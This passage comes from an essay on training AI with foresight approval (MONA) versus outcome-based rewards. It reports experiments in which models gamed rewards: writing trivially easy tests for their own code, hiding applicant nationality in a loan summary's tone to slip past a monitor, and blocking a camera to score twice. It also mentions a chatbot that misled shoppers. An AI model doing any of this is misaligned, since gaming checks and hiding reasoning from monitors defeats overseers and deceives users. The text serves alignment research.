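The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on the researchers' hidden tests.

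In the second, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, changing the nationality had little effect on the decision.

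The third was a simple game in which a program should push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the game. Heath (2026) calculated from the published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinarily trained program blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games. A program trained with MONA never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

In a further test directly relevant to hindsight judgements, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval of each loan summary with the result observed when a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make its decision. The hidden signals about nationality returned, even though training still covered only one step at a time. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences.

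This rule can block good strategies too. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it, so MONA would be unlikely to learn such moves. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correcting bad behaviour is enough. They also note that MONA can't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as flattery.

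The AlphaGo move also supports the opposing view, that approval given in advance can also be wrong and that outcomes reveal its errors. Outcomes showed that shoppers had approved of a chatbot that misled them, and cast doubt on the scores a language model gave to Intuit's business advice. People relying on the approval would not have seen either problem without the outcomes.

The two sides partly address different problems. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes to counter exaggeration, which takes one step, while MONA addresses plans that take several. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer foresight for future systems with superhuman abilities, combined with better ways to help overseers catch single-step exploits. Each group's own comparison supports its side. Judgements made after the simulated outcome worked better in Liang and colleagues' shopping task, while approval given in advance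 worked better in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task.

### Which objections apply to which use of outcomes

The force of these objections depends on what the developer does with the outcome:

| Use of the outcome | Example | Can the model affect it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the model for what follows its own actions | Cursor's Composer | Yes | It manipulates users or records, or finds strategies that nobody understands |
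| Grade its answers against independent events | Share-price advisories, stored forecasts | Not unless people act on the answers | It makes claims that fit any result |
| Train a judge on old cases, then use the judge as the reward | AdLlama, Scientific Thinker | No | It exploits the judge's errors |
| Test a judge trained in another way | Intuit's business advice | No | The developer keeps choosing versions that happen to pass |

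MONA's objection applies most strongly to the first use. It applies only weakly to the second, because an advisory can't set up a later reward by moving the share price. Cui and colleagues' method therefore avoids the most serious exploits, but this is due to the field they chose. A careers assistant trained the same way would influence both its users' choices and their later accounts of how things went.

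Training only the judge on outcomes breaks the direct link, since nothing AdLlama writes can change the clicks on old advertisements. But a judge learns whatever predicted success in its records. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. A judge trained on old loan records could approve such summaries too. If misleading advertisements got more clicks in the past, a judge trained on clicks will approve of new misleading advertisements.

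The protection also weakens if the developer keeps retraining the judge on the results of the model's own advice. If this happens every month, the model's influence on users still affects its reward, but a month later. The developer could instead update the judge with results from advice that people wrote, or keep a fixed set of old cases to check whether the judge's standards are drifting.

Ought describes a compromise for the business adviser. The model imitates actions that people chose in advance, and a predictor trained on long-term results picks among several that look about equally good. The predictor can correct small errors in human judgement, but it can't introduce a plan that no person would have approved or find an option like AlphaGo's surprising move.

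Heath's experiments are an early test of replacing the overseer with a trained judge. He trained two classifiers on recorded games, one to recognise the intended behaviour and one to recognise cheating, and used the difference between their estimates as the approval. In his best run, the program never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it had probably learned too little to do either. Unlike most developers, Heath also already knew what cheating looked like and could label it. A more useful test would train the program for much longer and use a judge trained only on which games ended well.
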